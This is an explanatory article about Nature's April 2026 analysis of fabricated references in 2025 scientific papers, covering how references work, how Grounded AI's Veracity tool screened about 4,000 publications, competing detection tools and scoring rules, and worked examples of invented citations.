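# Nature's April 2026 analysis of AI-fabricated references in scientific papers

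## What Nature reported, and how references work

On 1 April 2026, the journal Nature's news team published an analysis of scientific papers that cite works which do not seem to exist. The print version followed on 2 April. The team worked with Grounded AI, a company that verifies references, to screen more than 4,000 publications from 2025, and confirmed by hand that 65 of them had at least one such reference. Nature concluded that at least tens of thousands of publications from that year probably contain such references.

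The reporters Naddaf and Quill wrote the article. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, summarize its conclusion as saying that tens of thousands of publications "may" contain AI-fabricated references. The business blog Development Corporate extrapolates the raw rate to more than 110,000 publications, assuming that the rest of science resembles the sample.

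A reference is an entry in a paper's list of cited works. Nature calls a reference invalid if the publication it points to does not seem to exist. Other writers call it fabricated, whether a person or an AI made it up, or hallucinated if they blame a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. The word "seem" in Nature's definition matters because nobody can search everything ever printed, and a real pamphlet or conference paper can be very hard to find.

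### What a reference is for

A reader of a paper on mental health after bowel surgery could not find two of the works it cited and asked a librarian for help. The librarian, Waite, opened the journal issues where the articles should have been and found different articles there. Waite told Retraction Watch, a news site that covers withdrawn papers, that 12 of the paper's 14 references could not be traced. A reference should let a reader find the evidence for a claim.

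The damage depends on where in the paper the reference appears. Cohen and Yagel (2026), in *Did you cite your sources?*, describe what references do in each section of a medical article. In the introduction, they show what researchers already know and why the new study was worth doing. In the methods, they support the choice of a questionnaire or a statistical technique. The results section often needs no references, except in a review article, where the cited works are the data and an invented reference adds bad data.

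References also give credit. A fabricated one can credit a real researcher with a work they never wrote, as happened to the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac. Databases also record who cites whom, and universities and funders judge researchers and journals by measures based on these records. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that h of their papers have each been cited at least h times. A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations in a given year to each paper it published in the previous two years. Ansorge (2026), in *From existence checking to semantic auditing*, attributes the steady growth of reference lists partly to such measures. A single article now commonly cites fifty works or more, and a volunteer reviewer with two weeks to review it will not look them all up.

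### The parts of a reference, and where the records are

Here is a real reference, taken apart. It describes a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder of the references that ChatGPT makes up.

| Part | In this reference | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Walters WH, Wilder EI | Surnames and initials, in the order the paper prints them |
| Title | Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT | The most distinctive part, and usually the best one to search for |
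| Journal | Sci Rep | The standard abbreviation of *Scientific Reports* |
| Year | 2023 | The year of publication |
| Volume and issue | 13(1) | The journal's own numbering |
| Article number | 14045 | Many online journals use this in place of page numbers |
| DOI | 10.1038/s41598-023-41032-5 | A permanent code that leads to the article |
| PMID | 37679503 | The article's number in PubMed |
| PMC number | PMC10484980 | The number of the free full text in PubMed Central |

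The reference contains far more information than a reader needs to find the article. The title alone would be enough, as would the DOI, or the journal name with the volume and article number. All of these lead to the same record, so a reader can check them against each other. If one part is wrong, the others still lead to the work. If none of them leads to a work, or they lead to different works, the problem is more serious.

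The part of a DOI (digital object identifier) before the slash identifies whoever registered it, in this case the publisher of *Scientific Reports*, and the publisher chooses the rest. Anyone can enter a DOI into a public resolver, which forwards them to the article's page or gives an error if nobody registered it. Plenty of real works have no DOI, including many books, reports and older articles.

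Most scholarly publishers register their DOIs through Crossref, a membership organisation. The publisher sends in metadata such as authors, title and journal, often with the paper's whole reference list, and Crossref stores it and makes it searchable. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before any journal has reviewed them, uses a different agency, DataCite. So a DOI that is missing from Crossref may still be valid.

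The other indexes differ in how works get into them. The US National Library of Medicine runs PubMed, an index of biomedical articles that gives each one a PMID, and PubMed Central, an archive of free full texts. The library reviews journals before adding them to either, although some manuscripts enter PubMed Central because a funder requires their authors to deposit them. Europe PMC, from the European Bioinformatics Institute, carries the records of both and adds preprints and patents. The library's review of a journal does not mean that anyone has checked the reference list of each paper.

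OpenAlex, a free index covering all fields, assembles its records automatically from Crossref, PubMed, repositories and other sources. Google Scholar builds its index by crawling the web. It includes books, theses and obscure journals that PubMed doesn't list, so it is useful for finding real works that other indexes lack. But it also creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so an entry may show only that someone cited the work.

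### Why language models invent references

A language model produces text one short piece at a time. At each step it computes how likely every possible next piece is, given the text so far, and picks from the likely ones. If a user asks for a reference on a medical question, the model produces surnames that often appear near that subject, a title in the field's usual wording, a journal that publishes such work, a recent year, and numbers in the usual places. It doesn't look up a record at any step. If the true reference appeared many times in the training text, the most likely continuation may well be that reference. If the paper is obscure or doesn't exist, the most likely continuation will still look like a reference.

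*Confabulated references in the age of AI* (Fiorillo, 2026) describes an early test by Gravel and colleagues in which ChatGPT fabricated 41 of 59 references. Most of the fabricated references falsely combined real details, such as the names of researchers who work in the field and the name of a reputable journal.

The mistakes in a later test mostly fit this account. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (2026) reports on 2,736 references that the chatbot gave when asked about orthopaedic guidelines. About 7% were fabricated, and fewer than half were correct in every part. The year was wrong in 7% of them and the PMID in 37%. A year has only a few plausible values, so a guess is often right, whereas a PMID is a string of digits with no visible connection to the article's subject. Titles were wrong in 31% of cases, more often than page numbers, which is surprising because the title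 is the most meaningful part. DOIs are similarly hard to guess. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (2026) tested five models on orthodontic questions and checked by hand the 69 answers in which software had verified no references. Those answers contained 143 DOIs, none of which resolved or appeared in Crossref's records.

A search tool helps because the model can find a real record and copy it, but the model still writes out the reference itself, so errors remain possible. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (2026) reports that the AI search engine Perplexity and all but one of the other chat tools returned some invented references. The exception was OpenEvidence, a medical assistant. It may draw on the search functions of existing literature collections, but its makers have not disclosed its sources.

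Models have improved. Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated, compared with the 7% for ChatGPT-5. The three figures are not directly comparable because the tests set different tasks, and Jung, Yoo and colleagues warn in *Citation integrity in the AI era* (2026) against applying an error rate from one model or task to another. Part of the remaining problem is that models seldom decline to answer. "It's not frequent enough that GPT says 'I don't know'", the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers said in Nature's *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?* (2025).

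### Four kinds of faulty reference

*Fabricated citations*, a letter to The Lancet by Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), says that an author who lists a reference vouches that the source exists and that it supports the claim. The reference must also describe the source correctly. News reports about "fake citations" often don't distinguish between failures on these three points, though they differ a good deal in how serious they are and how they can be found.

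**A typing error** swaps two digits or misspells a surname. It does little harm, because the rest of the reference still leads to the work. Sometimes the mistake is not the author's. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) examined 828 references in computing education papers where the author names seemed to disagree with the records of the publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery. In 229 cases the printed paper was correct and the publisher's data was wrong. Only 22 were typos or similar human errors.

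**A real work with wrong metadata.** The work exists, but whole parts of its description are false or missing. One reference that Denny and colleagues found gives a brain-imaging study of programmers four authors, Krueger, Santander, Weimer and Leach. The study has six authors, and the reference omits Huang and Liu from the middle of the list. Missing authors were by far the most common error in the author field.

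**A work that does not exist.** Another paper in the same collection cites "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", listed as part of the proceedings of a 2020 conference. Denny and colleagues could not find this title anywhere, and no article in those proceedings begins on the page given. Andrew Luxton-Reilly, named as its author, is a real person and one of the researchers who exposed the reference.

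Researchers differ on where to draw the line between a real work cited with wrong metadata and a work that does not exist. The paper that cites the imaginary replication study also cites a real 2023 title, but dates it to 2024 and lists three authors who did not write it. Denny and colleagues present this as a hallucinated reference because it contains verifiably false details. Topaz and colleagues call a reference fabricated only if its title matches no existing publication, so this one would not count. Fiorillo classifies such mixtures separately, as chimeric references. Nick Morley of Grounded AI mentioned both kinds together, as "fake/frankenstein citations", in an April 2026 post about the work with Nature, *Large scale hallucinated citation problem in published literature*. Two careful teams could get different totals from the same reference list, so anyone comparing counts should check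 the definitions first.

**A real work may not support the claim** it is cited for. The reference is accurate, but the work concerns other patients, reaches a weaker conclusion, or doesn't address the point. Ansorge, who works on water research, cites a published paper that credits the idea of "virtual water" to articles from 2018, 2019 and 2024, although John Antony Allan introduced it in the 1990s. A database lookup would not catch this, so someone has to know the field or read the cited work.

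This last kind may well be the largest. Jung and colleagues cite a test of manuscripts written by two ChatGPT models in which 60% of the references were accurate, but only 22% of the citations in the text were highly relevant to the point being made. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that wholly invented references are the "tip of the iceberg" (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). He sees a larger problem in AI-generated references that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete, which nobody can yet detect well. Nature's 65 papers were counted for citing works that do not seem to exist, so a paper whose references were all real but irrelevant would have passed.

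Most of these faults are much older than ChatGPT. Systematic reviews have found errors in about one in four references in medical journal articles, according to Topaz and colleagues, quoted in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. (CIDRAP is an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota.) In an interview with the Chinese reporter 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz said the older errors were mostly careless ones, such as a wrong page number or a misreported finding, in references to real articles. On this view, references now sometimes cite articles that don't exist.

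The contrast generally holds, but people invented references before software could. Ansorge notes that paper mills, businesses that produce papers for paying clients, have produced fictitious texts since the 1960s, often with made-up reference lists. If a 2025 paper cites a work that doesn't exist, that is therefore good evidence that nobody checked the reference, and somewhat weaker evidence that a language model wrote it.

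## How 4,000 publications were sampled and screened

Grounded AI first drew 2025 publications at random from Europe PMC and Crossref. It took equal numbers for each month from each of five publishers: Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature (which also publishes Nature), Taylor and Francis, and Wiley. The selection covered journal papers, book chapters and conference proceedings in all subjects.

Nature said only that it sampled more than 4,000 publications, and did not publish the number from each publisher. If the sample was split equally among the five publishers and across the year, it included about 800 publications from each publisher, or about 67 a month.

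### Equal shares or shares of output

Grounded AI sampled the same number of papers from each of the five publishers, so a Sage paper counts for as much as an Elsevier paper, although Elsevier publishes several times as many. If it had sampled each publisher in proportion to its output, the share of bad papers in the sample would have been a direct estimate for the five publishers together. To get a combined rate from equal samples, readers would have to weight each publisher's result by its output, and they can't do that without the unpublished counts.

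Equal shares give every publisher enough papers to say something about it. In a proportional sample of 4,000, a publisher with 5% of the output would supply 200 papers, of which about three would be bad at the overall rate of 65 in 4,000. Equal shares raise that to 13, which is still too few to rank publishers. A publisher whose true rate was exactly average would by chance have between 7 and 20 bad papers about 95% of the time.

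Splitting the sample by month keeps it from bunching in one part of the year. If the rate was rising, a sample with too many papers from December 2025 could overstate the rate for the whole year. Retraction Watch reports that Topaz's audit in The Lancet found the sharpest increase in mid-2024. But each month has only about 335 publications, with five or six confirmed cases on average, which is too few to show a useful trend.

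### Where the reference lists come from

A screening project can take references from a paper's full text or from the list that the publisher deposits with Crossref. Deposited lists are quick to process because the publisher has often already split each reference into fields such as author, year and journal. They also exist for many papers behind a paywall. However, some entries have no title, only a surname, journal abbreviation, volume and page, so a checker has little to search for.

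The full text shows each reference as the reader sees it, along with the sentence that cites it. But software has to find and separate the references in a PDF, and if it cuts a title in the wrong place, the error looks like the author's. Badalova and Mayr list inaccurate PDF extraction first among the practical problems with checking tools. The Lancet audit avoided PDFs by using the structured files in PubMed Central's open-access collection, which limited it to biomedicine.

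### Looking for the cited work

Grounded AI's tool, Veracity, searches databases and the web for an exact match to each reference, or the closest one if there is no exact match. The Lancet audit instead started from identifiers, comparing the record behind each DOI or PMID with the reference. According to Badalova and Mayr, this allowed it to verify about 97.1 million of 125.6 million references, leaving about 23% that it could not check this way.

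A DOI can also mislead. In *The fake citation landscape*, Morley describes a reference that gives the wrong DOI for a real 2022 dental trial of light treatment for sensitivity after bleaching. Morley lists AI, faulty text extraction and typos among the possible causes. A working DOI can also lead to an unrelated article. So a checker has to search for the title as well, and Morley recommends opening the page for the journal volume and issue where the article should be.

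One of Morley's examples credits Tobias Holder with a 2021 *Nature Communications* paper called "Momentum-space topology in materials". Holder is a real researcher who has published on related topics in that journal, so the reference would look plausible to a physicist. But the journal has no such paper, and a web search for the title finds no close match.

Veracity treats a reference as most suspicious when it can't find a work that should be easy to find. *Nature Communications* puts all its articles online, so a failed search there is strong evidence that the article doesn't exist, much stronger than a failed search for a chapter in the proceedings of a small 1985 conference. According to SciFlow (2026), a writing platform that planned to build Veracity into its software, the problems the tool reports include sources that editors or reviewers may find difficult to verify. The drawback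 of this caution is that a book chapter or government report invented by a language model may be graded as less suspicious than an invented article in a famous journal.

### Major and minor mismatches

If Veracity finds a close match, it compares the details and grades each difference as major or minor. Grounded AI does not explain in its public descriptions of the tool how it distinguishes the two. Another researcher's published formula shows how much this distinction can matter.

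In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) checked 69,557 references produced by ten language models against three databases. Each reference could score up to 100 points: 60 for the wording of the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Naser called a score of 80 or more a confirmed match and a score from 65 to 79 a probable one.

Under this formula, a reference with the right title, the right year and entirely invented authors scores 80, so it passes as confirmed. If a reference to the ChatGPT study by Walters and Wilder shortens the title to "Errors in the citations generated by ChatGPT", it keeps seven of the ten words and earns 42 points. The correct authors add 20. If the year is wrong, it adds nothing, and the reference counts as hallucinated with a total of 62, even though a reader could find the paper in seconds.

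The cutoff also affects how many references are counted as hallucinated. In Naser's test, 45.3% of GPT-4o-mini's references counted as hallucinated with a pass mark of 80, compared with 16.7% with a pass mark of 65.

*CiteAudit* (2026) uses a stricter rule, without points. It counts a reference as hallucinated if the author list does not match a verified record, including when a real author is left out. The brain-imaging reference that omitted Huang and Liu would fail. Grading by severity lets a checker record such a fault without treating it as equally serious as citing a work that does not exist.

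That distinction is useful because most mismatches are harmless. In the computing education literature, Denny and colleagues found that most suspicious references were metadata mismatches, valid variants or ordinary irregularities. Badalova and Mayr tested five openly available tools, not including Veracity, on 104 references they had verified by hand, 33 with real problems and 71 without. The last column below gives each tool's precision, the share of its flags that were correct.

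| Tool | Problems found (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problem, but it flagged about half of the good references. At that rate, a paper with 50 good references would get about 25 false alarms, and 4,000 such papers would get about 100,000. This is a rough guide because Badalova and Mayr used only three documents, but a news team couldn't check anything like that number by hand and needs some way to put the worst cases first. Knowledgespeak's *Beilstein partners with GroundedAI to strengthen citation verification* reports that the scientific director of the Beilstein-Institut, a publisher that is adopting Veracity, calls the tool "semi-automated" even in everyday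 editorial use.

### Learning from 20,000 generated papers

People as well as AI can cause a mismatch in a reference. To estimate how likely it was that AI had made a given error, Grounded AI used AI models to generate 20,000 synthetic papers and studied the errors in their references. Morley wrote that the company used the ChatGPT API, which lets other software send requests to OpenAI's models.

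The company knows that AI wrote the references in synthetic papers, so it can count how often each kind of error occurs in them and compare that with papers written by people, ideally from before ChatGPT. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of AI-written references have a correct first author followed by made-up co-authors, and that 0.1% of human-written ones do. The pattern is then 200 times as common in AI-written references, so finding it is strong evidence that AI wrote the reference. If 10% of AI-written references and 5% of human-written ones have wrong page numbers, a wrong page number is very weak evidence.

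Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirmed the co-author pattern in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from published papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it without searching the web. Among the answers that named a real paper with a working identifier, 97.1% had the right journal and 95.8% the right year, but only 51.7% had the right author list. The wrong lists typically had the correct first author and invented co-authors. A careless human might omit or misspell a co-author, but would be unlikely to invent several.

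Specific invented works are much less useful as a warning sign. Fifty of the 69 published passages contained a fabricated reference, and the models almost never reproduced it. The titles the models gave averaged 0.34 in similarity to the published fabrication, on a scale from 0 to 1. A blacklist of every invented title in the 20,000 papers would catch little, so Grounded AI had to rely on general patterns.

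Those patterns differ between models. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses, respectively. But Opus got the authors right in 78.7% of those references, and Sonnet in only 28.7%. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) found that authors were the least accurate field for every model it tested, and that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was notably better than the others at DOIs. A tool calibrated on ChatGPT alone might therefore give the wrong weight to an error from another company's model.

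Naser measured how much accuracy a detector loses on references from a model it wasn't trained on. He trained a classifier to separate hallucinated references from real ones using only clues in their text, such as the number of authors and the year. It scored 0.876, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When he trained it on nine models and tested it on the tenth, the average score fell modestly to 0.834, but individual scores ranged from 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.672 for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. These figures are somewhat shaky because, by Naser's account, 58% of the references labelled hallucinated were probably real papers that narrowly missed the cutoff.

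It matters which ChatGPT models Grounded AI used, because even models from one company can differ. Among the references that failed Naser's check, 37% of GPT-5-mini's and 29% of GPT-5-nano's were only loosely inspired by a real work, compared with 1 to 3% for nearly every other model. The instructions given to the models also matter. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), models often left out the DOI or wrote "n/a" under instructions labelled "Non-Disclosure", but occasionally invented a DOI under other instructions.

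A bigger difference is that many authors don't ask AI to write the paper. They may choose the references themselves and use a model only to format them. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) provide the closest evidence in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*. They gave three models with web search the titles and author names for 931 real papers and asked for each paper's entry in BibTeX, a format that reference software reads. Of the details they could check, 83.6% were correct, 10.1% were missing and 1.8% were fabricated. Another 1.0% belonged to a different paper or the wrong version, and the rest were partly correct.

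A missing issue number looks like carelessness, and a tool calibrated on fully generated papers would probably not attribute it to AI. This hardly affects Nature's count, because the cited works exist, but it would be a serious problem for anyone using the same score to measure how many authors let AI handle their references.

Published references have also passed through authors, reviewers and copy editors, unlike those in a synthetic paper. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a study by Ansari of 100 fabricated references in papers that NeurIPS, a large AI conference, accepted in 2025. Ansari classed 66 as total fabrications and 27 as partly corrupted. In Naser's set of raw model output, only 6% of the references that failed the check bore no resemblance to any indexed work. The definitions differ, so the gap may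 be smaller than it looks. But editing could plausibly have repaired many of the near misses and left the pure inventions, which have no correct version to restore.

### From errors to a ranked list

Grounded AI then gave each publication a risk score, which combined the number of major problems in its references with the likelihood that AI had made them. Neither the company nor Nature published the formula.

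The ranking can change depending on whether the score multiplies or adds the number of major problems and the likelihood that they came from AI. Suppose one paper has six major problems, each with a 10% chance of coming from AI, and another has a single problem with a 90% chance. Multiplying gives the first paper 0.6 and the second 0.9, so the second ranks higher. Adding gives the first 6.1 and the second 1.9, so the first ranks higher.

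References that paper mills made up before chatbots existed may not resemble ChatGPT's errors. Because the ranking includes AI likelihood, a 2025 paper with references of that older kind would rank lower than its problems deserve. The papers at the top of the list look AI-made partly because Grounded AI selected them for that, so their appearance is weak evidence about how many fabricated references come from AI.

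Grounded AI ranked whole publications, which suits a claim about how many publications are affected. The ranking also works well for the most extreme cases, such as a paper on urinary-diversion surgery in which Topaz and colleagues had found 18 fabricated references out of 30. A paper with one fabricated reference is harder to catch, and such papers seem to be common. The Lancet audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, an average of 1.44, so it must have found exactly one in at least 56% of those papers. The true share with only one may be lower, because the audit could miss fabrications that had no identifier. Counting problems also makes publications with long reference lists more likely to rank high, because a review with 300 references has more chances to collect errors than a short report with 20.

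Ranking individual references would avoid both difficulties. An obviously fabricated reference would reach the top regardless of the paper's other references. But several top-ranked references might come from the same paper, so the checkers would cover fewer papers for the same work. A compromise is to rank each paper by its most suspicious reference, which is enough if the aim is to find papers with at least one fabricated reference.

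The reporters manually checked the 100 publications with the highest scores. A paper with one invented reference among 60 real ones could easily have ranked below those 100, in which case the reporters would not have checked it by hand.

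## What a fabricated reference looks like

Nature printed one fabricated reference with notes explaining why each part looks right. It has a DOI and cites a nonexistent 2022 article, "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", by Jessica Schleider, Madelaine Abel and John Weisz, on pages 351 to 378 of volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. Naddaf and Quill (2026) report in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* that an AI generated the reference as part of a 2025 study, so it does not come from one of the 65 papers.

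### The Schleider reference, part by part

The first author, Schleider, is a psychologist at Northwestern University whose research fits the subject. Schleider's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a research interest in single-session interventions, which are treatments designed to help in one sitting, and dozens of grants to study them.

The co-authors are real colleagues. Weisz supervised Schleider's doctorate at Harvard, and the two published *Implicit theories and youth mental health problems* with Abel in 2015. That paper pooled earlier studies on whether young people who believe that personal qualities are fixed have more mental health problems. The fabricated reference has the same three names in the same order, so the whole author line may well come from that paper. The journal names are also similar. The real paper appeared in *Clinical Psychology Review*, and the fabricated reference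 cites *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*.

Naddaf and Quill's notes point out that the authors have used some of the title's words in real titles. The second half of the title would suit almost any review article. Annual Reviews' contents list for volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* (2022) includes a real article called "Psychopathy: Current Knowledge and Future Directions".

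The journal publishes reviews, so a survey of one kind of treatment would fit there. It has published one volume a year since 2005, so volume 18 is correct for 2022. A language model could learn that number from any other reference to a 2022 article in the journal.

The page numbers are plausible too. They make the invented article 28 pages long, and the real articles in the volume run from 18 to 37 pages. Like all 20 real articles, it begins on an odd-numbered page. But page 351 falls inside a real article on recurring depression, and page 378 inside the next one, on suicide among African American adolescents.

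The DOI, 10.1146/annurev-clinpsy-081219-102012, does not resolve. A real article in the same volume, on the training of clinical psychologists, has a DOI that differs only in the last six digits, 10.1146/annurev-clinpsy-081219-092500.

Someone who searches for the reference's lead author, subject and journal could find a real review and mistake it for the 2022 article. *Can a Single Session Impact Mental Health for Teens?*, a Breakthroughs podcast page from Northwestern's medical school, links to that review, which Schleider wrote for the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*.

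### Frankenstein references and Nature's definition

Joe Shockman, the chief executive of Grounded AI, calls these references "Frankenstein" citations because a model assembles them from pieces of real publications. He told Nature that they look real to a person but don't refer to anything real. His colleague Morley uses "Franken-references" more broadly, to include real papers with the wrong authors or journal. The label therefore doesn't show whether the cited work exists, which Nature's count depends on.

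Morley has collected examples from published papers. The table below applies Nature's definition of an invalid reference to five of them.

| What is wrong | Example from Morley | Invalid under Nature's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented work | A 2022 review of hearing loss in people with chronic kidney disease, by Jamaldeen, Tan, Healy and others, in the *Journal of Nephrology* | Yes |
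| Invented work with a real DOI | A 2020 article on needle sampling of thyroid nodules, in *Cancer Cytopathology*, with a DOI that leads to a different article | Yes |
| Real work with a dead DOI | The 2022 dental trial of light treatment for sensitivity after bleaching, in *Clinical Oral Investigations* | No |
| Real work with other people's names | A 2017 article in *Diabetes* on growing human beige fat cells from stem cells, under the names Gofflot, Chartoire and Vasseur | No |
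| Real work in the wrong journal | Kramer and Boelk's study of family conflict in hospice care, in a social work journal that did not publish it | No |

The work that the thyroid reference describes is missing, although its DOI leads to a publication with a different title. The definition is slightly unclear about which of the two has to exist, but Nature presumably means the work described.

Anne-Claire Guénantin, Nolwenn Briand, Émilie Capel and others wrote the article on fat cells, but the false reference credits it to Gofflot, Chartoire and Vasseur. They are the first three authors of a 2007 paper in *Cell* about gene activity in the brain, and their names appear exactly as they would in a reference to that paper. The Schleider reference seems to have come about in a similar way, with a real author line attached to another title. But the title of the fat cell article is also real, so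 a reader can still find it. This reference would not count as fabricated in the Lancet audit or Nature's analysis, but Denny and colleagues would count it.

Kramer and Boelk's study appeared in the *Journal of Pain and Symptom Management*. The false reference lists a journal on social work in end-of-life care, with a volume, an issue and page numbers. A model could mix up the two journals, as could a person who reads both. Rao and Callison-Burch found 94 references with the wrong journal or conference among the 2,793 that their three models wrote. In some of these, the model confused journals from the same publisher, such as *JCO Oncology Practice* and the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*.

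*Nature* does not always apply its definition so strictly. Naddaf and Quill call a reference that Cabanac found in a dental journal "invalid". Its title resembled that of a preprint Cabanac had posted in 2021, but it gave *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. A reader could guess that the authors meant the preprint, and the dental journal later corrected the reference to cite it. Taken literally, though, the reference described an article in *Nature* that does not exist. In some other papers, the mismatches could plausibly have been human errors, and the reporters could not decide how to classify them.

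### One hundred references from NeurIPS

Morley chose examples to illustrate types, so they can't show which types are common. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues give a longer list in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. They work for GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and checking references. They scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers the conference accepted and published 100 references from 53 of them, each with a note on what was wrong.

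In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted these references into five categories, giving each reference a main category for its most obvious fault and a second for a further fault.

| Category | Meaning | Main category | Second category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | No overlap with any real work | 66 | 1 |
| Partial attribute corruption | A mixture of real and invented details | 27 | 3 |
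| Identifier hijacking | A working DOI, arXiv number or link that leads to another paper | 4 | 29 |
| Placeholder hallucination | Unfinished text, such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2 | 4 |
| Semantic hallucination | A title that suits the field but belongs to no real work | 1 | 63 |

Ansari gave every reference two categories, so all 100 were bound to combine more than one kind of fault, though Ansari presents this as a critical finding. The most common second category, semantic hallucination, also adds little information. A made-up title in an AI paper will nearly always suit the field, so it isn't surprising that 50 of the 66 total fabrications also fall into this category. Ansari did the sorting alone, so there is no measure of how often a second person would have agreed.

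GPTZero's notes support only the weaker claim that most of the references have several faulty parts. Typically neither the title nor the authors match anything, and often the journal or conference has no such paper. For a few references, the notes list only one fault. One of these credits an unknown title to Lei, Wang, Ying and Zhou, who have written a real paper together. Another gives a real title, "Expectation maximization pseudo labels", with entirely invented authors. A checker who excuses any reference with a single wrong part would miss both.

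The "total fabrication" category is also less certain than its name suggests. One of the references describes a paper called "Mineclip", about labelling videos, by Mehdi Azabou and others. Its arXiv number leads to an unrelated paper, and Ansari treats the reference as a total fabrication with a hijacked identifier. The researchers who had cited it later told GPTZero that they had meant "Mine your own view", a real paper by Azabou and different co-authors, which nobody could have worked out from the title they gave. Some of the other 65 may also have started as references to real works.

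The share of false references that are entirely invented depends partly on how the checkers search. Of the 30 hallucinated references that Denny and colleagues confirmed in computing education papers, 13 were entirely invented and 17 combined a real title with false details, always including some false authors. GPTZero's software flags references that it can't find online, so it is more likely to catch entirely invented works. Denny and colleagues also looked for references whose titles matched a real paper but whose authors did not, which finds more of the mixtures. The difference between GPTZero's 66% and their 43% is therefore weak evidence that AI researchers and computing educators get different kinds of false reference.

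Ansari also suggests a sixth type, in which a model repeats a fabricated reference from its training data. The evidence is one reference to a paper called "Neuralrgb-d", which GPTZero found in a NeurIPS paper on a method called NFL-BA and Ansari also found in a preprint on the same method. But the preprint appears to be an earlier version of the NeurIPS paper. If so, the researchers probably copied the reference from their own draft.

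### Signs of AI and signs of human error

Some of the NeurIPS references contain details that a person would be unlikely to write. Four have page ranges that start with consecutive digits: 1234–1243, 1234–1245, 2345–2354 and 4567–4576. Another has the arXiv number 2401.00001. The listed authors include "John Smith and Jane Doe" and, in a different paper, "John Doe and Jane Smith". The name "Firstname Lastname" is harder to interpret, because a model may have failed to fill in a template, but a person could also have typed it as a reminder and forgotten to replace it.

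Shmatko and colleagues list the errors they consider typical of AI. A model may blend or paraphrase the details of real sources, or invent an author, a title or a DOI. It may also expand an initial into a guessed first name, or add or drop authors. The researchers exclude spelling mistakes, dead links and missing page numbers because people make these errors too. Their list is useful, but dropped authors are weak evidence of AI, since one of their own examples of an ordinary flawed reference is missing an author.

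A reworded title is also weak evidence of fabrication. Harvard's psychology department lists the real 2015 paper by Schleider, Abel and Weisz as *Implicit theories and mental health problemsin youths*, with the words of the published title reordered and a space missing. The department last updated that record in July 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT was released.

Even a reference that mixes two real papers can have an innocent explanation. One NeurIPS reference credits "DeepFM", a paper on predicting which links people click, to Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba at a 2015 conference, but the names, year and conference all belong to a different paper. A model could have blended the two, but a researcher who copied an entry in a bibliography file and changed only the title would get the same result. Another reference lists "Why Physically-Based Rendering" as the author of a work called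 "Physically-based rendering". Its journal, issue, year and pages match a real article, so this looks more like a software error that put a heading in the author field than a source invented by a model.

Software faults also explain many bad DOIs. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined references that had failed an automatic check of AI survey papers. Only 5.1% were pure hallucinations, while 78.5% cited real papers whose details the software had garbled when it extracted the text from a PDF. In 29 cases a DOI broke off after "10.48550/ar", the beginning of an arXiv DOI. Another 12 DOIs began with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, although it had not published the papers. Faulty extraction would not normally replace one publisher's code with another's, so these 12 are more likely to come from a language model.

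The number of wrong parts helps show whether a reference describes the right work at all. When Rao and Callison-Burch's models got the author or year wrong, they usually also got the journal and DOI wrong, because they had described another record. In other cases, a single part was wrong and the rest led to the right paper. People also copy the wrong record, so several wrong parts together don't by themselves indicate that AI produced the reference.

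The rest of the reference list gives better evidence. One NeurIPS paper had 13 of the 100 references, and in most of those GPTZero could match neither the title nor the authors. One paper in the computing education study had seven. A slip in copying could explain one strange reference, but probably not 13 in the same list. Counting strange references doesn't help with most of the NeurIPS papers, because 49 of the 53 had only one or two. Ansari reads these low numbers as a sign that the authors used AI only to polish or fill gaps in their reference lists, but the references alone can't show that.

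### Why a specialist may believe it

A specialist judges a reference partly by whether it fits what they know about who works on which subject, who writes with whom and where they publish. These details are often correct in a fabricated reference, including in the one that attributes an invented paper to Tobias Holder. Someone from outside the field would not recognise Holder's name, so it would give them no extra reason to trust the reference.

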